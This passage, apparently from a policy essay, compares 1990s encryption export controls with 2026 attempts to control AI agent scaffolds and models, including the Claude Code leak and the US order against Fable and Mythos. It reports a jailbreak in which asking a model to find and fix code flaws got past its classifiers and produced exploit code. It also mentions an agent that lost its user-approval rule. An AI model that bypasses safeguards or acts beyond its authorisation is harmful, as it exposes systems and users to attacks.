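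Better models are probably another part of the explanation. Kimi K2.6 varied by 8.5 points in the earlier experiment and its successor, Kimi K3, by only 1.7 in the later one, although the tasks and scaffolds had also changed. Older coding scores collected in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) show a similar pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6 to 53.6 per cent depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored from 73.2 to 77.6. The newer models had less room to improve, but that doesn't fully explain their narrower range, because the best scaffold eliminated 30 per cent of the older model's failures compared with the worst, and only 16 per cent of the newer models'. Part of that 16 per cent may come from combining two versions of Opus.

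Zhang and colleagues expect the gap to last. They argue that a better model makes fewer mistakes, but the scaffold determines what happens after a mistake. They also point out that Anthropic redesigned parts of Claude Code's scaffold as its models improved instead of removing them. Dan and colleagues' logs give a reason to doubt that the gap will last. The time an agent spent testing depended mainly on the model, and a model that decides to run the tests itself doesn't need a scaffold that makes it do so. Agents that tested their work after the last edit had roughly twice the odds of success.

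The gap can be much larger outside general programming. In *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of analysing data about where molecules sit in tissue, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4 per cent in a slightly modified version of a minimal scaffold, 48.1 per cent in Claude Code and 61.7 per cent in the Latch agent. The two larger scaffolds helped most on tasks with many steps. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o's success rate on simulated customer service for a shop ranged from 40 to 67 per cent, but the test had only 15 tasks, so the difference was four tasks.

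| Task | Model | Worst scaffold | Best scaffold | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 100 tasks | GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 65.5% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Coding, 100 tasks | GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 63.5% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Coding, 100 tasks | Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 60.5% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Coding, 642 tasks | GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | Dan and colleagues |
| Coding, 642 tasks | Kimi K3 | 96.0% | 97.7% | Dan and colleagues |
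| Coding, 642 tasks | Inkling | 84.1% | 91.6% | Dan and colleagues |
| Spatial biology | Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.4% | 61.7% | *SpatialBench* |
| Customer service, 15 tasks | GPT-4o | 40.0% | 66.7% | *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* |

The kind of task also affects whether a result in one scaffold predicts the result in another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently the same models ranked across different scaffolds, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. The result was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research, but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, where they use websites. The second figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost 0 to 0.58. A regulator who wanted to know what a scaffold adds would therefore have to test it on the activity that caused concern, such as breaking into networks. None of these experiments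 tested scaffolds on such an activity.

### How hard a scaffold is to rebuild

The developers of mini-swe-agent describe it as a 100-line agent. Kimi K3, a downloadable model, solved 97.5 per cent of Dan and colleagues' tasks in it, and only one more task in OpenCode. The best closed system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, solved 99.4 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex solved 96.9 per cent. Someone with a downloadable model and a 100-line scaffold could therefore match one of the leading commercial products on this test, within the margin of error. The systems differed more on the 51 hardest tasks, where Kimi K3 solved 88 per cent in mini-swe-agent, GPT-6 Astra 90 per cent and Claude Opus 5 98 per cent. We can't tell how much of Opus 5's lead comes from Claude Code.

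Like Adam Back's three-line RSA program, mini-swe-agent relies on software already on the computer. A capable model can use the command line to search files, edit them and run tests. Extra tools can even make an agent less successful. Zhang and colleagues cite a case in which the software company Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to two and its success rate rose from 80 to 100 per cent.

Simple scaffolds can cost more to run, however. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent, twice as many as in Pi, though GLM-5.3's token use was about the same in every scaffold. A rule that kept good scaffolds from foreign users might therefore double their costs with some models without much reducing what they could do.

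*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that most of the scaffold code in commercial products is unnecessary for a good score on coding benchmarks. Their developers put much of their effort into preventing destructive actions, recovering from errors, controlling costs and making the product pleasant to use. A company that lets an agent work on its customer database needs these features, but someone attacking a stranger's network can do without most of them, especially the safeguards.

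Some evidence suggests that scaffolds affect both how many tasks agents finish and how well they follow rules. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on 156 cases involving banking rules. One model, qwen3.8-flash-next, handled 93.6 per cent of the cases correctly in a scaffold with a reviewer, but 82.1 per cent in one where it had to search for the bank's policy. Another, deepseek-v4-flash, was also sensitive to the scaffold, but the newer deepseek-v4.1-flash was not. If a control pushed people toward minimal scaffolds, some would get agents that were about as capable but more likely to break a rule.

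People don't have to write or improve a scaffold by hand, because a model can do much of the work. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, started three models with a minimal scaffold and had each of them improve it in a loop:

1. The agent attempts a set of tasks and looks through the records for failures that keep recurring.
2. It proposes small changes to the scaffold to prevent those failures.
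3. It reruns tests and keeps a change only if it passes them.

The researchers gave the models no help from human engineers or stronger agents. They tried MiniMax M2.5, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and GLM-5 on three benchmarks, and scores improved in all nine combinations, including on tasks that the models had not used to find the changes. The largest relative gain was 132 per cent, which would raise a score of 20 per cent to about 46. The models improved a minimal scaffold even though they were evidently not good enough to get the most out of it.

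*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) went further and let GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite all of its scaffold's source code, including the prompt and tools, while the model's weights stayed the same. GPT-5.6 Sol started with a small working version, and a fixed program continued to call the model, run its commands and record the results. These parts were provided, but they are the easiest to write.

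This changes what a licence could achieve. In 1995, a foreign programmer who could not get an American encryption program had to find someone who understood cryptography, whereas one with access to a good model can now ask it for a scaffold. That scaffold may also work better for the model than one the programmer could download. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), an overview of this research, concludes that no single scaffold is best for every model.

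Specialised scaffolds may be harder to replace. None of these studies measured how long an outsider would need to reproduce the Latch agent's 23-point advantage over the minimal scaffold in spatial biology. If that advantage came from knowledge that few people have, a control might delay competitors. But the rule would have to describe that particular product, and officials could not justify it with evidence about agents in general.

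### The Claude Code leak

Anthropic kept the source code of Claude Code private and gave users a compressed version that computers can run but people struggle to read. On 31 March 2026 it released version 2.1.88 through npm, a public registry where developers download software. The package included a 59.8-megabyte source map, a debugging file that links the compressed program to the original code. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage that contained the full source.

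VentureBeat reported that Chaofan Shou, an intern at the blockchain company Solayer Labs, posted a link to Claude Code's source code on X. Within hours, people had copied the code to GitHub. *Inside Claude Code* puts it at more than 512,000 lines in 1,900 files, about 5,000 times the length of mini-swe-agent.

Anthropic confirmed the leak and called it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, said the team had made a mistake in a manual step of its release process. The company said the leak exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, for Fortune, that the code did not include the Claude models' weights. The code revealed how Claude Code assembles the context for each request, how it has a model review its work to organise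 its memories, and which features Anthropic had built but not released.

Anthropic tried to remove the copies by sending GitHub a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). The act lets a copyright owner ask a website to take down infringing material, and the website usually complies without waiting for a court. Anthropic's notice named a repository (a project's folder on GitHub) and claimed that most of its forks, which are copies that users make under their own accounts, infringed to the same extent. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), GitHub disabled the whole network of more than 8,100 repositories because the network had over 100 repositories and Anthropic had claimed that most of the forks infringed.

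That was a very large takedown by GitHub's standards. TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims* says that all the notices GitHub processed in 2025 affected 47,228 repositories. Anthropic's single request affected about 17 per cent of that number.

Most of the 8,100 repositories should not have been included. Many were forks of Anthropic's own public Claude Code repository, which did not contain the leaked source. One developer, Theo, lost access to a fork in which he had only edited a skill file. Cherny said the overreach was unintentional and that Anthropic was working with GitHub to fix it. Within hours, according to Jenkins (2026) in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, Anthropic narrowed the request to one repository and 96 forks, about 1 per cent of the repositories GitHub had disabled. The 8,100 in that title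 is the number of repositories, not notices.

Anthropic had already sent GitHub takedown notices in March 2025, after an early version of Claude Code exposed its source that February. GitHub applied one notice to a network of 438 repositories and another to a network of 15 (GitHub, 2025).

The 2026 notices made direct copies harder to find on GitHub, but they could not affect the unknown number of copies that people had already downloaded. *Inside Claude Code* reports more than 40,000 forks before the removal. That is about five times the number of repositories that GitHub disabled, so the two counts probably cover different things.

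#### The overnight rewrite

Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer who had used Claude Code heavily, put the leaked code in a public repository, then replaced it with a Python version called Claw Code. Jin directed the rewrite with a tool built on OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Jin, writing as instructkr (2026), described in *Rewriting Project Claw Code* waking at 4 am to news of the leak and publishing the Python code before sunrise. By comparison, volunteers had needed 1,000 hours to scan and correct the books containing PGP 5.0.

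The overnight version was much less complete than this comparison suggests. Jin had copied the structure of Claude Code in a few hours, but not everything it could do, and acknowledged that the copy was "not yet a full runtime-equivalent replacement". Most of the commands in the instructions printed summaries of the new code or lists of the original's commands and tools, and none gave an agent a task. Developers later produced a more complete version in another programming language, Rust, which makes up 96 per cent of the code in UltraWorkers' *Claw Code*.

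Jin also called the work a "clean-room" rewrite. In a traditional clean room, one group studies the original and describes what it does, and a separate group that has never seen the original writes new code from the description. Jin, however, had studied the leaked source, and the project included a command to compare the Python version with a local copy of that source. Jenkins thinks Claw Code may count as an adaptation of Anthropic's program, in which case it could infringe copyright, but no court had decided this. She also says parts of Claude Code may have no copyright protection, because US law requires a human author and Anthropic reportedly used Claude Code to write about 90 per cent of the program.

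According to the project, Claw Code received 50,000 stars on GitHub within two hours and later more than 100,000. These stars are poor evidence of how many people used it. A star is a one-click bookmark, and many people probably added one because the story was in the news.

#### What copyright can show about export controls

Copyright protects how a program is written but generally not the method behind it, so a sufficiently independent rewrite can be legal. Export rules usually describe what software does, so translating a controlled program into another programming language would not take it off the list. If Claude Code had been on a control list, Jin's Python version might have been too.

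An official enforcing an export rule has no equivalent of the DMCA notice, which Anthropic could use to get thousands of repositories taken down quickly without proving anything to a judge. The government would have to threaten or prosecute people for sending the code abroad, which in the 1990s took years and produced no convictions of software authors. Threats and prosecutions could frighten people more than a takedown does, but foreign users would have the code by the time the government acted.

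So the leak is fairly strong evidence that nobody can recall a popular scaffold after publication. It is weaker evidence about scaffolds that companies never publish. Claude Code's source had stayed mostly private until Anthropic made a mistake, although outside developers had already reverse-engineered some of it. The leak also doesn't show how valuable the secrecy was. Axios and Nolan both expected competitors to learn from the code, but neither could measure whether it improved any competitor's agent.

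AI companies disagree about the value of keeping scaffolds secret. eWeek's *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents* contrasts Anthropic with OpenAI, which deliberately publishes parts of its scaffold, and suggests that OpenAI expects its advantage to come from its models, speed of development and distribution. If OpenAI is right, a government that restricted scaffolds would be protecting software that a leading company already publishes in part.

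### What a copied scaffold still needs

A copy of PGP worked by itself, but someone who downloaded Claude Code's 512,000 lines of source code on 31 March still needed a model before the software could fix bugs. This is the biggest difference between encryption software and agent software, but how much it matters depends on where the model runs.

#### Models on a company's servers

The provider of a hosted model can refuse a customer, limit the number of requests or withdraw the model. US officials used this control in 2026 when they ordered a company to cut off access to its models. The provider can also see much of what an agent is doing, because it receives the context with every request. The NSA never had comparable means of controlling or monitoring the use of PGP.

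A control on the scaffold adds little in this situation. The provider can refuse requests from a customer it identifies and doesn't want to serve, whichever scaffold they come from. A customer it can't identify, perhaps because they use a reseller or a false account, can use a hundred-line scaffold instead of a controlled one, and the provider may never notice.

An agent can also keep running after one provider cuts off access, because many scaffolds can send their requests to another service with a change of settings. The agent might perform worse with a model the scaffold was not written for, but the user could ask the new model to adapt the scaffold. Refusing access to hosted models therefore works best when all providers of similarly capable models do it, or when one company's model is far ahead of the rest.

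#### Open-weight models on the user's own machines

A copied open-weight model is much more like encryption software. Its developer cannot withdraw it or monitor its use, and anyone who has a copy can run a scaffold with it indefinitely. In October 2026, the model Kimi K3 and the scaffold mini-swe-agent were both freely available, and Dan and colleagues found that together they solved 97.5 per cent of a set of realistic programming tasks. An American licence requirement for other scaffolds would not have stopped anyone from combining them.

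The remaining obstacle is hardware. PGP ran on an ordinary home computer, but the strongest open-weight models are too large for one. A government could therefore still limit the use of local agents by restricting chips or access to data centres. Shipments of equipment would be much easier to track than copies of a hundred-line program, but the restrictions would not affect people who already had enough computing power.

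Small models are the exception, since many people can run them at home. *Mingbird* (2026) describes a scaffold designed to help models with 2 or 4 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) complete tasks on Windows computers. Weak models like these may depend more on a good scaffold than Kimi K3 does, so restricting scaffolds could hold them back more. This would fit poorly with the usual reasons for an export control, because it would most hinder the users with the least capable agents. Even those users could ask a stronger hosted model to write the scaffold once, then run it on their own computers without further help from the provider.

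## Attempts in 2026 to control models and agents

In 2026 the US and Chinese governments both tried to keep some AI technology from foreigners. The United States cut off foreigners' access to two models that ran on an American company's servers. China proposed to control transfers of the technology itself, including agents built for defence and other sensitive work, but not access to models running on a company's servers. China also ordered Meta to undo its purchase of an agent company. Neither government tried to require licences for general-purpose agent software.

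### The order against Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both used the same underlying model. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Fable was for everyone else and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with cyberattacks.

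On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring all foreign nationals from using either model without a licence. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* cites a Bloomberg report on the letter. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its other models kept running.

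Lutnick had used an is-informed letter, which took effect immediately, without a published rule or a comment period. Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sold chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called this letter's breadth unprecedented.

Lutnick cited two powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets it require a licence when an item might end up with military-intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. The new requirement applied worldwide, so even a programmer in Canada needed a licence. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual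 basis for using the second power, but knew of no precedent for applying it to every country.

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026), they asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the Act requires before officials identify an emerging technology for control. They also asked whether other models had the same capability and what would persuade the department to lift the order.

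### The dispute over the jailbreak

The government acted because of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the administration's side, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. In his account, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated the jailbreak. Officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw Fable, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that the order was therefore a last resort.

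Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Fable had found several vulnerabilities this way and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. All eight of the other models it tried could write the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Anthropic's own small model, Haiku 4.5.

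Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem look small. Amazon is a more credible accuser than most, because it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little to gain from a shutdown. Anthropic's tests dealt with the flaws in Amazon's report, while the government may have worried about what a skilled attacker could do next with the same trick. But the results make it doubtful that the order kept this capability from anyone, since a foreign attacker could have used Kimi instead.

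Some people suspected the order was revenge against Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models of similar ability. Two weeks later, however, it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and OpenAI agreed. That weakens the idea that officials cared only about Anthropic, although they did not order OpenAI to comply.

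### How the order ended

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable, which had far more users and stronger safeguards, stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick could change the list "at any time".

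The exemption for Anthropic's staff corrected a serious flaw in the original order, which, as Rozenshtein had pointed out, might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading AI companies were born abroad. The share locked out was probably lower, because some of them will have become citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not affect.

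On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three things that Anthropic had agreed to do:

- look for security risks and deal with them
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Fable came back on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

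By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and passed them to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for research.

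The bargain resembles the 1996 one, in which the Clinton administration let companies export 56-bit encryption if they promised to build key recovery. Officials got very few key recovery products in two years, whereas Lutnick got a new safeguard and a list of commitments in less than three weeks. He had more leverage because Anthropic could not sell its best model to anyone, while the encryption companies could keep selling 40-bit products as they argued. Anthropic had also recently filed to list its shares, and, as Bove notes, investors would not like a company whose products the government could turn off.

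### Is using a hosted model an export?

Someone who uses Fable over the internet sends it text and gets text back, while the model's weights stay on the server. The Commerce Department treated this use as an export, although BIS, its export office, had been telling cloud companies otherwise since 2009.

In the first of three opinions, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) said that renting out computing power was not subject to the EAR, because the provider did not send the customer any goods, software or technology. The provider also did not have to ask about customers' nationality. This advice may help explain why Anthropic had no way to tell foreigners from Americans when the order arrived.

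Learn Export Compliance, a training website, summarises the series of opinions, which includes one from 2011 about cloud companies' foreign staff. The third, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), dealt with customers who ran programs on a remote server without downloading them. BIS concluded that "there is no export of software", even when a foreign government used encryption software that it would have needed a licence to receive.

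An export lawyer objected at the time. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* gave the example of a foreigner who uses Photoshop on an American server exactly as if it were installed at home. If export controls are meant to deny people a capability, it shouldn't matter much where the program runs. This is the best argument for what Commerce did in June 2026, but it is an argument for changing the rule, because BIS had considered the question and decided that an export means sending something.

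The opinions also leave Commerce more room to act than they first appear to. BIS warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different duties, and one of the facts in that case was that the provider could not see what its customers were running. Anthropic can see each request, and it kept customers' Fable data for 30 days to catch jailbreaks. In 2014 BIS added that using a remote program might still involve an export of technology. Cloud companies also always needed a licence if they knew their service would directly help someone build chemical or biological weapons, or missiles in certain countries. That duty would also cover providers of hosted agents.

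Rozenshtein called the authority for the order at least "facially plausible", but thought its strength depended on what Commerce was controlling.

| What Commerce might be controlling | How well export law fits | Who would lose access |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Well, since the weights are the technology | Foreign employees who handle the weights |
| Dangerous answers, such as code for an attack | Arguably, if the answer is information needed to develop or use a controlled item | Foreign users who get such answers |
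| Any use of the model | Poorly, under BIS's earlier opinions | Every foreign user |

The order covered the third row, and Commerce could try to justify it with the second. It could argue that if Fable's safeguards were unreliable, any foreign user might get a dangerous answer, so officials had to block them all. Whether that is reasonable depends on how good the safeguards were, which Anthropic and the government disagreed about.

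The Harvard Law Review essay was more sceptical. Giving something to a foreigner inside the United States is a deemed export only if it "releases" technology or source code, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access was not a release. Mayer Brown added that the rules define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not name such an item.

Commerce would probably reply that access to a model gives foreigners part of the technology, because they can copy the model through distillation. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The essay answers that people can also reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, and the deemed-export rule excludes object code anyway. This comparison is a little generous to Anthropic. Distillation is more than theoretical, since the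 company itself has often warned that DeepSeek and other Chinese labs were extracting its models' abilities. Even so, it takes a massive number of queries, and a narrower order could have targeted only the customers who send that many.

The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But Treasury's powers come from a different law, which exempts "informational materials", and it has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

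### The Legion LegalTech suit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Its platform depended on Anthropic's models, and its software team included Canadians working from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the complaint as calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". The complaint probably overstated the harm, because Anthropic's older models were still available, but Legion argued that in such a fast-moving market it could never catch up with competitors after falling behind.

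Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable and asked the court to cancel the order. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026), Legion claimed that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export control law, the emergency-powers law and the law on how agencies make decisions. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports Legion's argument that no entry on the control list covered cloud access to a model. It also invoked the exemption for informational materials, as Bernstein had for his encryption program.

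The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case without having won any rulings. Bernstein's suit also ended after the government changed its rules, but it lasted eight years and he won several rulings in that time. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, as saying afterwards that every company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption".

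Anthropic had the best case and the most money to bring it, but it didn't sue. While Legion was in court, Anthropic was thanking the administration for its "ongoing partnership". Software companies in the 1990s had similar reasons to stay on good terms with the licensing office. If the government sends another such letter and withdraws it within weeks, a court may again not get to decide whether remote access is an export.

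### China's draft catalogue

China has a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with permission. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. It would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the other 26.

China's 2026 export controls ban the export of some AI agents, but two reports describe the banned agents differently. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes them as agents that serve key national information infrastructure, national defence and core government affairs. Chan's *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026) describes them as agents designed for use in highly sensitive environments. If a Chinese company built an agent to run a power grid in Pakistan,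 Chan's description would probably cover it, but the Global Times description might cover only agents that serve China's own grid.

The ministries defined these agents by the job they do, so they did not have to decide how many tools or how much memory makes a scaffold dangerous. That kind of question caused trouble for the American rule on satellite images. The drawback is that the same framework can run agents for a defence ministry and a shop. The ban would stop a contractor from selling the finished defence agent abroad, but the framework's general-purpose code is often already public.

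The reports mention restrictions on models but not on agents. Chan says the draft could restrict models with 2 trillion parameters or more, or with certain world-leading capabilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both above that size. Like the 40-bit limit, the parameter threshold is a number officials can check, but a developer could get under it by building a slightly smaller model. That is presumably why the draft also mentions capabilities.

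Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) also lists technologies for AI-driven malicious code and AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. Controls on vulnerability discovery could cause the same problem as the 2013 controls on intrusion software, because defenders look for vulnerabilities too.

#### Open-source releases and remote access

The controls would not cover technology that is already public through an open-source release or a published paper. Kimi K3 is probably exempt, since anyone can already download its weights. A future open model above the threshold is less certain to be exempt. The commerce ministry said that exports involving open-source AI could qualify for easier treatment, including automatic licensing, which suggests that a developer might still have to apply, even if officials always approved. Under the American exclusion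 for published software, publishing the software is enough to exempt it. China's proposal is closer to the encryption rule of 2000, under which authors could post their source code freely but had to notify the government.

The ministry would not control access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The rules also would not cover websites, apps and other hosted services, or small models that run on a user's device. But a Chinese company that installed a large restricted model on a foreign customer's own machines would be transferring the technology and might need permission. It could get easier treatment if it ran the model abroad in its own data centre.

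| Way of using a large restricted model abroad | US order of June 2026 | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Through a website, app or API | Needed a licence | Not controlled |
| On the developer's own servers abroad | Needed a licence | Controlled, with easier treatment |
| On the customer's own machines | Needed a licence | Controlled |

China's approach is commercially convenient, because DeepSeek and Alibaba can keep selling access to foreigners. In July, Reuters reported that officials had discussed a stricter option with large technology companies, which was to restrict overseas access to the most advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft also fits the distinction BIS drew in 2009 and 2014 between sending somebody a program and letting them use it. A supplier can quickly cut off a customer who only has access.

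#### Registration before the rules are final

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, but exporters had to start registering transfers of the listed technologies on the day the ministries published it. They register on a government website and have to keep doing so until the final catalogue takes effect. Transfers include selling a technology to a foreign company, licensing it for use abroad, or letting a foreigner gain control of it. The duty also covers exports that were already under way.

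In China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026), the consultant Leonhard Xu stressed that export control usually doesn't mean a ban. The lawyer Ting Peng thought the registration rule could affect investments and company takeovers as well as ordinary technology deals. Registration burdens exporters much less than licensing would, and officials will learn who is selling what before they decide what to forbid. The US government never had a record like this for encryption, because its files left out everyone who hadn't applied for a licence.

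### Beijing's order on Manus

In spring 2026, Chinese officials blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, a company that makes a general-purpose agent, and told the parties to undo it. Manus began in China but had moved staff and operations to Singapore before the purchase. The order came from the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks, just over two weeks before China published its policy framework for agents, according to PolicyCN's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

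This is the closest a government has come in 2026 to keeping an agent product from a foreign company, and officials used their power over a sale rather than an export rule for agents. A government can put pressure on a company's owners, staff and contracts even after the company has moved abroad, but officials could not have done the same with a volunteer project that anyone can copy. A buyer also cannot easily give back what it has already learned from the other company's engineers.

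The State Council, China's cabinet, then tried to stop other companies from doing what Manus had done. Its rules, effective from 1 July, require authorisation before restricted technology leaves the country and forbid indirect transfers through staff postings, training or technical guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *China’s New Outbound Investment Rules Signal a Harder Line on AI*. The Jerusalem Post reports that the rules target "Singapore-washing", or moving a Chinese company to Singapore before selling it.

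The concern with staff makes sense for agent software because a few engineers who know why a scaffold works can quickly write another one. A rule that covered only the code would miss most of what Meta was buying. But restricting staff also places a heavy burden on the engineers, who may need permission to take a job in another country.

### Rules on how people use agents

China's main policy on agents hardly concerns exports at all. Three government bodies published it on 8 May 2026, and Geopolitechs translated it in full. It asks for a clear division between three kinds of decision:

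- those that only the user may make
- those the agent may make with the user's authorisation
- those it may make by itself

Users keep the right to know what the agent is doing and the final say over its actions. Under such a rule, the developer of an email agent would have to decide in advance whether deleting messages needs approval. Summer Yue's agent had the approval requirement only as a sentence in its context, and it lost that sentence.

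How strictly officials supervise an agent depends on where people use it. In sensitive sectors, regulators will decide which uses to allow, and may require developers to file information, test their products and recall faulty ones. For entertainment and office work, the framework relies mostly on companies to assess themselves. It also proposes platforms for registering each agent's digital identity and capabilities.

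Much of the framework is still a plan. It directs agencies to study, explore and develop things, and it sets few duties that a company could violate today. However, the Standardization Administration of China (2026) has scheduled a firmer rule, a mandatory national standard on basic security requirements for agent applications.

The same framework encourages companies and universities to work on open-source agent frameworks and increase their international influence, and it supports adapting Chinese agents to foreign laws and customs. Beijing therefore wants most of its agent software to spread abroad, and the October draft makes exceptions for a few sensitive kinds. US officials in the 1990s did the opposite, restricting encryption exports in general and making exceptions for banks and other favoured customers.

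The US remote-access rule of November 2026 regulates the supply of chips to data centers that serve Chinese companies, so BIS did not have to argue, as Commerce did in June, that logging in to a computer is an export. The rule might make it hard for a Chinese company with a good scaffold and an open-weight model to rent enough computing power to run thousands of agents, but it would make little difference to someone running only one.

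#### The bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would settle the argument about remote access by amending the export control law to give BIS power over remote use of items already subject to the EAR. The bill would apply to agents only indirectly. A company's unpublished scaffold is subject to the EAR, so BIS could in principle require a licence for foreigners to use it on an American server, even though Congress has never defined a scaffold.

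Two other House bills deal more directly with how AI systems behave. Congressman Gottheimer's covers tracking agents and revoking their access, and the other covers shutting down dangerous models. Based on descriptions from Gottheimer's office and Politico, neither bill distinguishes the scaffold from the model or limits who may have a copy of the scaffold.

This may not matter for Gottheimer's purpose, because an organisation can list its agents and revoke their passwords without deciding which lines of code belong to the scaffold. But an export rule would need a precise definition, because a developer has to know whether a file is covered before posting it. None of these three bills seems to offer such a definition.

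### Speed, reach and substitutes

The measures differed greatly in how soon they had an effect and whom they affected.

| Measure | When it began to bite | Who had to comply | What foreigners could still get |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order on Fable and Mythos | Within hours | Anthropic | Older Claude models, rival models, all scaffolds |
| China's draft catalogue | Registration at once; bans and licences later | Chinese exporters | Hosted access and anything already public |
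| Order on Manus | After Meta had bought the company | Meta and Manus | Other companies' agents |
| China's agent framework | Gradually, as agencies write detailed rules | People who build or offer agents in China | Nearly everything |
| US remote-access rule | November 2026 | Chip suppliers | Models, scaffolds and smaller amounts of computing power |

The June order was the fastest, because one company controlled every working copy of the models, but also the least precise. Officials wanted to keep Fable from hostile foreigners, but Anthropic's American customers lost it too, in a single evening. The order also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute while the institute was testing the models for safety. The export rules of the 1990s similarly affected Americans, many of whom ended up with 40-bit encryption because companies found it easier to sell one version everywhere.

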